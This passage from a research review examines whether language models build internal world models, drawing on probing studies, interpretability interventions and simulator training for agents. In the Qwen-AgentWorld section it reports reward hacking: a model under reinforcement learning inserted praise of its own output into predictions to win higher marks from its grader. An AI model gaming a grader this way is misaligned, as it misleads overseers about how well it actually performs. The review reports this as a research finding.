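The Othello results show that training on the next token alone can produce a state representation that the network uses. Finding out whether a particular language model has one requires probing that model, because its training differs from that of the Othello networks. The Othello networks of 2025 were trained on 20 million games from a single world, while a language model has to divide its weights among thousands of worlds, most of which appear far less often in its training text.

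The contrast between random and purposeful data is probably the most useful warning. Text is much closer to championship games than to random ones, because people write about the moves, routes and experiments worth trying. A model trained on such text may do well on ordinary questions but go wrong after a step that no sensible person would take. Text also contains a remedy that taxi routes lack, because people write down rules, mistakes and the consequences of wrong turns.

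One direct test on language models gave results that resemble those from Manhattan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues asked eight models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, to place three people in three seats from a list of clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when they gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether a further clue was possible, its answers were consistent in only 21 per cent of situations. The most consistent model reached 53 per cent. All eight could write out their reasoning. The models are now old, and this test is also strict, because each situation allowed five possible inconsistencies. Still, the puzzle is a very small world, with only six possible arrangements.

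Detkov and Thomson checked their result on pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion weights. They took family relations between 512 people from Wikidata and changed the names. They then fine-tuned some models on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and others on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models had to complete facts that followed from the sentences, with none of the premises in the prompt. Models trained on the first wording gave about 1 per cent correct answers. Those trained on the second got 73 per cent of grandparents right, and 45 per cent of the answers about pairs of relations that exactly undo each other, such as predecessor and successor.

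The figure for grandparents overstates the models' ability, because "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" nearly states the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed such hints in an artificial world, accuracy dropped from 92 to 50 per cent. The models did not learn from either wording that if Ines is Dana's parent, then Dana is Ines's child. This seems to be difficult because parents can have several children. A small transformer got 99 per cent of these answers right in artificial families where every parent had exactly one child, but only 63 per cent when there was a one-in-ten chance of a second child.

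## What has been found inside pretrained language models

Ordinary text, unlike a game of Othello, comes with no record of the true state of its world. Facts that have known answers whatever a text says, such as where Marseille is or when Cleopatra died, are therefore convenient targets for a probe.

### Maps and timelines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. They compiled six lists of names, ran each name through a model, and recorded the activations at its last token. They fitted a linear probe to predict a latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations, and tested it on names left out of the fitting.

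| List | Names | Probe predicts | $R^2$, 7 billion weights | $R^2$, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | position | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | position | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | position | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
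| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

A more flexible probe, a small neural network, gained at most 0.02 on any list. A linear function can therefore recover whatever the models store about place and time.

Gurnee and Tegmark also recognised that a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's position from the correct answers during fitting, then put every French town in the middle of France. The resulting world map would still look impressive. To check for this, they fitted the probe without any places from one country, tested it on that country, and repeated the procedure for the others. For the largest model, the probe put about 16 per cent of all places closer to a town's true location than it put the town itself, compared with 7 per cent when no country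 was left out and 50 per cent expected from random guesses. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might instead store membership of larger regions, such as Scandinavia.

They then looked for signs that the models use this information. In the smallest model, they found a neuron that tracked release dates. They gave the model prompts such as "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" and held the neuron at different values, which changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried: a song, a film and a book. They also ran the model on Wikipedia text with four neurons set to zero, one at a time. Zeroing one of the space neurons raised the loss on the word "Europe" by 1.97 after a phrase about the tallest active volcanoes, which means the model gave the word about a seventh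 of its original probability.

So the model uses some of the information the probes found. But of the ten contexts where removing the release-date neuron worsened predictions most, only two called for the digits of a year, and most of the others called for the title of a song or album. No experiment moved a city on the internal map to see whether the model's answers about distance or direction changed to match. So we know that the model uses rough information about period and region, but not whether it uses coordinates.

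### How much geography word associations contain

The models certainly learned geography from text, because the letters in "Marseille" don't show where it is. But Li and colleagues require that a world model be *learned*, so it also matters whether a network did more than copy the associations between words. Nearby places share languages, weather and neighbours, so texts about them share vocabulary, and a network could place them near each other from those associations alone.

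Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, each a fixed list of 300 numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near a given word. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. The same kind of linear probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for positions and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death.

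The vectors contain clues to location that are not a map in the ordinary sense. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue". Each clue is weak, but a probe can combine hundreds of them to estimate where a place is.

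Llama-2 did clearly better, with an $R^2$ of about 0.88 for positions in Barenholtz's rerun of the smallest model. He argues that most of this advantage comes from sorting places into the right countries. Differences between countries account for 96 per cent of the variation in latitude on this list and 97 per cent in longitude. Guessing the average position of each place's country would therefore beat every probe in the table. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, against 0.06 for one set of static vectors. No probe could put historical figures from the same century in a meaningful order.

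Barenholtz also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that Paris in France and Paris in Texas had separate vectors. These reached 0.79 for positions and 0.80 for years of death, compared with 0.82 for Llama-2 on the same people's years of death. The comparison favours the article vectors, because each name was already matched to the right article and because the names came from Wikipedia. The article vectors were also much less precise about positions. Half of their predictions fell within 2,450 kilometres of the true place, compared with 760 kilometres for Llama-2.

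One of Barenholtz's results counts against his own reading. An ordinary probe mostly captures differences between countries, since they account for most of the variation. He removed everything a country label could predict from Llama-2's activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe ordered places within their countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. After he also removed what the static word vectors could explain, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So the model contains finer geographic information that neither country labels nor these word vectors account for, though richer associations might still explain it.

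The probe did not generalize to new regions. When fitted without one continent, it did worse there than a constant guess at that continent's average position, whichever representation it used. If the model's activations formed a flat map, a linear probe fitted to four continents should have located places on the fifth. Longitude also wraps around, so 179° east and 179° west are close together, but a linear probe puts them at opposite edges. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) examines whether models represent this loop, but reports that its method does not give precise coordinates.

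The same objection applies to probes for other properties. In 2026 Sofroniew and co-workers found that the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict which emotion a character in a story feels, although the stories never name the emotion. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in stories that another group had generated from the same instructions. These averages predicted which of twelve emotions the character felt 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. In a story about a man who has lost his job and faces arrest, for example, the words "job" and "arrest" already suggest that he is desperate.

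### Keeping track of who has what

Facts that depend on how a text combines its words are a better test. "The key is in the box and the coin is in the jar" has the same words as "The coin is in the box and the key is in the jar", so averaging the word vectors gives the same result for both sentences. To answer questions about both correctly, a model has to keep track of which object is in which place. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, Belinda Li and co-workers showed in 2021 that a linear function can extract an entity's changing properties and relations from a language model's activations at different points in a text.

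*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism for a harder version of the task, in which characters may believe different things. Attention makes lookbacks natural, because at any token the network can search earlier tokens and copy what it finds there. The story about the key shows how a network could answer a question this way:

1. While the network reads the story, it gives each object and each place a tag for its order of appearance. At the word "box", it stores the tags "first object" and "first place" together, and at "jar" it stores "second object" and "second place".
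2. The question "Where is the key?" arrives, and the network retrieves the key's tag, "first object".
3. An attention layer looks back for the place stored with that tag. It finds "box" and copies the tag "first place" to the end of the question.
4. A later layer looks back for "first place" and copies the word "box" into the answer.

If Ann later moves the key to the jar, the network has to store a new pair of tags and use it instead of the old one. But if Ben left the room before she moved it, the network has to use the old pair to answer a question about where Ben thinks the key is. It therefore has to keep both pairs, along with some record of who saw what.

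An intervention can show whether a network passes along tags rather than the words themselves. Suppose a second story has the same structure, but the key is in a drawer. An experimenter copies the activation at the end of its question into the first story, at a layer between steps 3 and 4. If that activation holds the word "drawer", the network will answer "drawer". If it holds only the tag "first place", the network will look up the first place in the first story and answer "box". A probe that could read the correct answer in both stories would not distinguish these possibilities.

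A network that works like this has a state representation that static vectors could not supply. It does not need a dynamics model, because the key's location is stated in the text. It would need one to work out something unstated, for instance that the key falls on the floor when Ann turns the box upside down.

### Choosing the rhyme first

Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that a language model can also represent what it is going to write. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it had selected the word that would end the line. When the researchers changed that word, the model wrote a different line.

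Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeated this on a newer Claude model. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the researchers could already read the word "fight" from the model's activations. When they replaced the representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme had also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the representation of a later word had affected an earlier one.

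This rules out the common view that a language model prepares only the next word, without anticipating where the sentence is going. Looking ahead also makes sense as a result of next-token training, because poets choose the middle of a line to suit its end, so a network that predicts the end will predict the middle better. The star graph task, on which networks failed to learn to look ahead, has no such clues.

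However, the plan covers only a few words of text. It shows that the network represents its own likely future output, but the network could make such a plan without knowing what happens to soldiers who march into the night.

### A workspace of unspoken words

The researchers found "fight" with a new method, the Jacobian lens. Its purpose is to find the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one, $t'$. If we nudge $h_{\ell,t}$ slightly, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ changes too, and a matrix of derivatives records by how much. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over tokens and over a thousand prompts:

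$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

A nudge may matter in a single prompt only because of what that prompt asks for. Averaging across prompts keeps the general tendency. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the step that normally turns the last layer's output into word probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words.

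The method also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction among the activations. Typically, about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer. They compare it with the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, the small part of the brain's contents that is available to many processes at once and that we are conscious of. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

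The experiments on unspoken facts matter most for the question of world models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

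Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "ant" direction worked only because it partly encoded the number 6, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Different parts of the network can also use the same direction. The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers changed appropriately. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The success rate is modest, but if the model had stored only a table of separate sentence patterns, there would be no reason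 to expect one edit to change three facts consistently.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active directions at every token. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on the two-step prompts fell to near zero when they did this over a wide range of layers. On school-level mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage if the model wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They think the written steps hold what the J-space would otherwise have to hold. This result fits the theory of chain of thought and comes from a large commercial model instead of a toy model. However, it shows written steps replacing an internal workspace, not adding knowledge of the world.

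The lens has serious limits, most of which the researchers list themselves. It can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is an unstructured list, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which belongs to which, and the lens would miss the bindings between objects and places in the story about the key. Some readings have no apparent meaning. The lens finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and the researchers can't tell whether there is nothing to find or the lens fails there.

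Most of the evidence also comes from the company that built the models, though there has been some outside scrutiny. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the neuroscientific theory, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing in May and June 2026, partly in response to their queries. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is not an independent replication of the main experiments.

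### What a readable representation proves

Gurnee and colleagues give an unusually clear example of a model representing information that it uses for only some tasks. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another. After they swapped Spanish for French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for a currency. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that they had inserted. The lens had shown the word "Spanish" about equally often in all of these tasks, so a probe would have found the language even where the model didn't rely on that representation.

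The model can also use information that the lens does not show. It could continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width while the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model must therefore have kept the line length in another form that the lens could not read, much as the Othello network kept its board in a form that the first linear probes missed.

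Whether a model uses a representation depends on the task, and testing this requires an intervention. Millière and Buckner cite a simple example. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer "cabinet". When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at choosing the verb. This shows that the model relied on that information, but the choice of verb also depends on tense and meaning, which the experiment did not alter.

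Edits to world knowledge are similarly incomplete. Changing "spider" to "ant" changes the model's answer for the number of legs from eight to six, but 30 per cent of such swaps failed even in the larger models. In another test, the researchers built representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of prompts. Swapping the rest changed it in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the change from spreading into the J-space. This is good evidence that the model relies mostly on the J-space for these prompts, but the lines of text show that the J-space doesn't contain everything the model knows about a situation.

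Even information that a system uses may be arranged badly for the task. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, found this in simulated robots and did not test language models. Their systems plan by predicting the result of many sequences of actions, representing each result as an internal vector, and choosing the sequence whose vector is closest to the goal's. In a task where the robot pushes a block into position, probe scores for the state and the actions differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$ between four versions of the system, but success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 per cent.

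For example, suppose one number in the vector gives the block's position, and another gives the brightness of the room multiplied by a hundred. A linear probe can read the position perfectly, but the distance between two vectors depends almost entirely on the light, so the planner will prefer plans that end in the right lighting. Wang and colleagues improved this setup by also training the network to identify the action that led from one state to the next and the action that would lead towards a goal. A language model doesn't normally choose plans by measuring distances between vectors, so the gap may not be the same size there. But its later layers also have to use what the earlier ones store, and a high probe score doesn't show that they can.

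A map of cities, a record of where the key is and the name of an unspoken animal are all representations of a state. Gurnee and Tegmark say that their maps do not amount to a dynamic causal model. Among these experiments, an arithmetic problem comes closest to showing dynamics. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 reaching the top of the list at successively deeper layers. Interventions confirmed that those depths mattered to the calculation. The network carried a state forward through a series of operations, each of which used some of its limited layers. But arithmetic has exact rules that appear throughout the training text. For a kitchen or a computer system, reading the present state with a probe does not show whether the model can predict the next one. To test that, researchers have to give the model a situation and an action and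 compare its prediction with what happens.

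## Language models asked to predict how an environment will change

Comparing a model's written prediction with what happens works for things that are hard to probe for, such as whether a cup under a running tap fills up, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

How well a language model predicts changes in an environment depends heavily on what it was trained on. Zhu distinguishes between the knowledge of the world that a model picks up from ordinary text and the knowledge it gains from explicit training on logs of actions and the environment's responses. Both kinds of training can use the same next-token loss. If a model predicts a game well after training on 40,000 logs of it, this shows that next-token prediction can produce a dynamics model from suitable data, but the model may have known very little about the game beforehand.

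### Turning on a tap

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of models without such training. The test used 31 small text games about everyday and scientific ideas, such as mixing paint or getting a bath to the right temperature. GPT-4 received a list of every object and its properties, an action, and in most conditions the rules of the game, and had to write the next state.

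Each step has two parts, the change the player's action causes and the change the environment then makes by itself. For example, turning on a tap changes it from off to on, and then water fills the cup in the sink. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in cases where something changed and GPT-4 wrote out the whole next state.

| Rules in the prompt | Changes caused by the action | Changes the environment makes by itself | Whole step at once |
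|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 77.1 | 38.6 | 59.9 |
| Written by a language model | 76.1 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| None | 70.8 | 24.4 | 54.1 |

The whole step looks easier to predict than its second part, the environment's own changes, because in many steps only the action changes anything. When GPT-4 listed only the differences between the two states, its best score on the environment's own changes rose to 49.7 per cent.

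Removing the rules lowered GPT-4's score on the effects of actions by about six points, but it lost more than a third of its correct answers about the environment. This is probably because ordinary text makes it clear what "open" and "take" do, while how fast a bath cools in a particular game is partly the programmer's choice. With the rules in the prompt, the test therefore measures both what GPT-4 already knew and how well it applies stated rules. Its errors clustered on properties that need arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. When it had to predict the effects of actions and the changes in the environment together, it also left some properties unchanged that it got right when it handled the environment separately, so it didn't always use what it knew.

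Four of the researchers tried the task themselves on the five games where GPT-4 did worst, and averaged 80 per cent against GPT-4's 49. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had picked the examples so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right. GPT-4 is also an old model now, and these results are mostly useful for the distinction between the two kinds of change.

### Pulleys drawn in code

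Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested language models on pulley systems, whose behaviour depends on how their parts connect. Four models, all versions of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, received 810 diagrams as drawing code, which gives the position of each rope and pulley. They had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

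The models estimated mechanical advantage correctly 23 to 26 per cent of the time. The true values ran from 1 to 5, so guessing among them at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. The models' estimates tended to rise with the true value, but mainly because they gave higher answers when there were more pulleys. Once Robertson and Wolff accounted for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true value.

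In a second experiment, each working system appeared next to a jumble of the same parts. The models picked the working one 80.7 per cent of the time, but their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 once chose correctly but explained that the working system had more pulleys, when both had three. *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025), a shorter account that covers only these two experiments, takes this mismatch as a sign that models have internal world models that their explanations don't reflect.

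The third experiment makes that interpretation much less plausible. Robertson and Wolff replaced the jumbled system with one that looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight, and asked which system would need less force to move the weight. The two models they could still test got 50.8 per cent right, which is chance level. In the second experiment, the models had probably detected that one system was jumbled without working out how a pull on the rope would reach the weight. Interpreting a machine from its coordinates is hard, though, and newer models might do better.

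### Training on recorded interactions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly compared prompted and trained models in *From Word to World*. They tested whether the models' predictions are accurate and stay consistent over a whole task, whether they improve with more data and carry over to new conditions, and whether they help an agent. They prompted seven commercial models with either no examples or three. They also fine-tuned two small open models on the logs of an agent run by GPT-4o, with 40,000 or 70,000 logs for each of four environments, and on 160,000 single exchanges for the fifth.

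| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

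These percentages count only replies that matched the real one exactly, which makes the prompted models look worse than they are. GPT-5's score on SciWorld rose from 13 to 49 per cent after it saw three examples, which can't teach much science but do show how the game words its replies. Some of the fine-tuned model's lead must also come from having learned the wording. Text matching can also make a model look better than it is. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a high score for matching text doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one. For example, a predicted shop page might be correct except for the price.

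The near-perfect scores also depend on the simulating model receiving a full description of the starting state. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, this description includes things the agent can't see, such as a tomato in a closed fridge. If the agent puts a mug in the fridge and opens it again later, the model has to list both the tomato and the mug. This requires it to keep track of the state and apply the rules, but not to guess what is hidden.

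Within these limits, the fine-tuned models learned more than particular rooms. When ALFWorld's layouts changed, or new types of room appeared, agents succeeded about as often in the simulation as in the real environment. The models were given the new layouts, and the household's rules stayed the same. The test therefore shows that the models can apply those rules to new layouts, but not that they could cope with new rules.

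The amount of training data needed varied with the environment. Accuracy in the three rule-based worlds levelled off at about 20,000 logs, and a model with 1.5 billion weights was enough to learn most of their dynamics. Accuracy in WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 logs, and accuracy in StableToolBench was still improving at 160,000 samples.

### Playing a whole task inside the simulation

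Predicting one step from a correct history is easier than running a simulation, where each prediction becomes part of the history for the next. To test the simulation, Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside it, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. With the fine-tuned Qwen model, this ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop across seven agents.

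A high ratio means that the actions agents chose in the simulation also work in the real environment, but it doesn't mean that every prediction along the way was right. The simulation could also count a run as a success when the same actions would fail in the real environment. GPT-4o-mini finished every TextWorld game in the simulation, but only 69 per cent of those runs succeeded when replayed in the real environment.

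GPT-4o's low ratio on WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when Li and colleagues began the simulation with real search results. The model seems to have learned how the shop works but not what is in stock, which it could not work out with any amount of computation.

The simulations were also less reliable for weaker agents, whose odd choices rarely appear in logs made by GPT-4o. The taxi-route networks had a similar problem with detours. When Li and colleagues trained a simulator for SciWorld on the same number of logs but drew them from four agents instead of one, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81. They present this as a marked improvement, but GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at these tasks, and its success on replay rose only from 6 to 10 per cent. For the four agents that contributed no logs, average success on replay barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 per cent. More varied logs ought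 to help, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do.

### Simulating real software

In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) on Alibaba's Qwen team applied the same approach to the software that agents use, rather than to small, tidy text games. They trained two models, the larger with 397 billion weights, to predict how seven kinds of environment respond: software tools, web search, a command-line terminal, programming projects, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, the models read and write text descriptions of the screen.

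The training had three stages. The first was ordinary next-token prediction on specialist texts in fields such as law and medicine and on interaction logs, which came from a collection of more than 10 million. During this stage, the team ignored most of the loss on replies that only echoed the action. The second stage used 7,094 examples in which a model reasons in writing before it predicts. The third was reinforcement learning, with most of the reward coming from a language model that graded each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The model being trained learned to exploit the grader by inserting praise for itself into the predicted replies, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, which earned it higher marks. The team countered this partly with programs that checked some predictions.

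In the main test, a language model scored 2,170 predictions from 0 to 100 by comparing them with what the real environments had returned. In a separate test, programs checked specific facts, such as whether a file the agent had changed earlier showed its new contents.

| Model | Graded by a language model | Checked mainly by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, before this training | 54.7 | 60.0 |
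| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |

The training clearly improved the Qwen model, but it leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point on the first test and comes fourth on the second test (second, according to the paper's text). So commercial models with no special training as simulators predict how real software will behave about as well as a model that had it. This is a big change from the text games, but it still doesn't show what models learn from ordinary text, because their developers train them on much more than text from the internet.

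Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8. As with the online shop, the model would have to know facts that are not in its context and that keep changing.

Zuo and colleagues also ran the reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, starting from a model without the earlier simulator training. Its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and its score on web search, which this training did not include, rose from 20.2 to 32.0. They attribute this to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions, which may be partly right. But the model can't have learned what is on the web from terminal logs, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps. A good part of them could come from learning what kind of reply earns a good grade.

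The written reasoning gives some idea of how the model reaches its predictions. In one case, it had to predict what would happen when a command fetched data from a local web server and passed it to a formatting program. It reasoned that Node.js was not installed, so the server had never started. The fetching command would therefore fail silently and pass on nothing, and the formatting program would report a specific error. In another case, it counted the characters in a file, including the invisible line breaks, and got the exact size of 53 bytes. A single forward pass might not have had enough layers for either calculation. But every model in the main comparison that could reason before predicting did, so the scores don't show how much the reasoning added.

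### Better predictions and better agents

An agent can use a simulator to check an action before taking it. In WebShop, a purchase ends the task and can't be undone, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4 to 34.9 per cent. The paper reports this as a gain of 5.5 per cent, meaning percentage points; the relative gain is 19 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained between one and four percentage points, depending on the number of checks. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.7 to 33.3 per cent with two checks but reached only 25.6 per cent with fifty. The simulator had learned from logs that included whether each task succeeded, so in this role it grades purchases as much as it models the shop.

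Learning to predict an environment may also prepare a model to act in it. Li and colleagues trained one set of agents to predict the environment's replies, then taught them to act, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. These agents did better in ALFWorld and SciWorld than agents that had skipped the prediction stage. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, Li and colleagues report a 15 per cent gain on SciWorld but do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. The agents trained to predict also received an extra 1,000 logs from the environment, so the benefit may come partly from seeing more data.

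A simulation can be useful without being accurate. Zuo and colleagues trained search agents entirely in worlds with invented facts and web pages, and the smaller agent's score on real search tasks rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The agent had learned how to search, and searching works much the same way whatever the facts are. An agent's improvement after training in a simulator is therefore only indirect evidence that the simulator predicts the real world well.

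More direct evidence comes from predictions an agent makes in its own reasoning. In one task, a model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as unknown. Before the simulator training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, added the address to the list of known recipients, and passed. Across a set of terminal tasks, the share of such predictions that came true rose from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent, and the share of tasks solved rose from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent. The prediction figure covers only the steps where the model wrote down a prediction, so it could also have risen because the model chose easier things to predict.

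## How internal representations change during long reasoning

As a model's reasoning fills its context, the same word can produce different activations at the end of a long chain of thought than at the start. Long reasoning might therefore build up a model of the problem inside the network, or it might only add text that the network uses like a file of notes.

### A grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) showed that context alone can rearrange a network's activations. They built a simple artificial world by placing 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid and generating a random walk between neighbouring words. The open model Llama-3.1-8B was given only the list of words from the walk and had to predict the next one. The researchers averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions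 in which they varied most. After enough text, the 16 points formed a grid.

To track this change, they measured the energy

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours on the grid have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly, and Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it. The words' old meanings don't vanish, though. When they arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the next two.

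The state of this world is just the latest word, and the grid shows which words can follow it. A model that used the grid to predict the next word would have acquired something like a dynamics model without any change to its weights.

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy information from the previous word into the current one. Others look up an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. This always gives a legal step, because consecutive words in the walk are neighbours. Switching off the 32 strongest lookup heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest copying heads cut it to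 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 0.85.

The copying could also produce the grid. Suppose each word starts with a random vector of length 1, and the network adds the average of its neighbours' vectors. With thousands of entries per vector, the cosine similarity between any two words starts near 0. After the addition, it is about 0.4 for two neighbours in the middle of the grid and 0.1 for two middle words that are diagonal to each other, while it stays near 0 for opposite corners. Arditi found that one round of this mixing was enough to make a grid appear in the plot. The mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to form in the real model, since the copying heads work from the start.

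*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post by jackransome, tested whether the grid affects the model's predictions by removing the three directions that held most of it. The probability the model gave legal next words fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing three random directions had no effect. So the grid may be more than a byproduct. But those three directions also help to tell the 16 words apart, so removing them could have hurt the copying itself. The experiment also used only one arrangement of the words.

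### Maps that models struggle to use

A better test of a map is a task that copying can't solve. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, confirmed that similar maps form in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They then put the walk in a user's message and asked for the next word in the reply, instead of letting the model continue the walk directly. Only an instruction and a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, but the models struggled to name a legal next word. Their activations still matched the grid just as well as before.

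Lepori and colleagues call a representation that is readable but unused *inert*. Arditi's mechanism would explain the failure, because it looks up what followed the current token earlier in the walk, and a formatting token doesn't appear earlier in the walk.

Their second task, adaptive world modelling, needs the map itself. After the walk, the model sees examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and has to apply the rule to a new word. The paired words never appear side by side in the walk. The open models got about 40 per cent right on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so these models could learn the rule from examples and mainly lacked a usable map.

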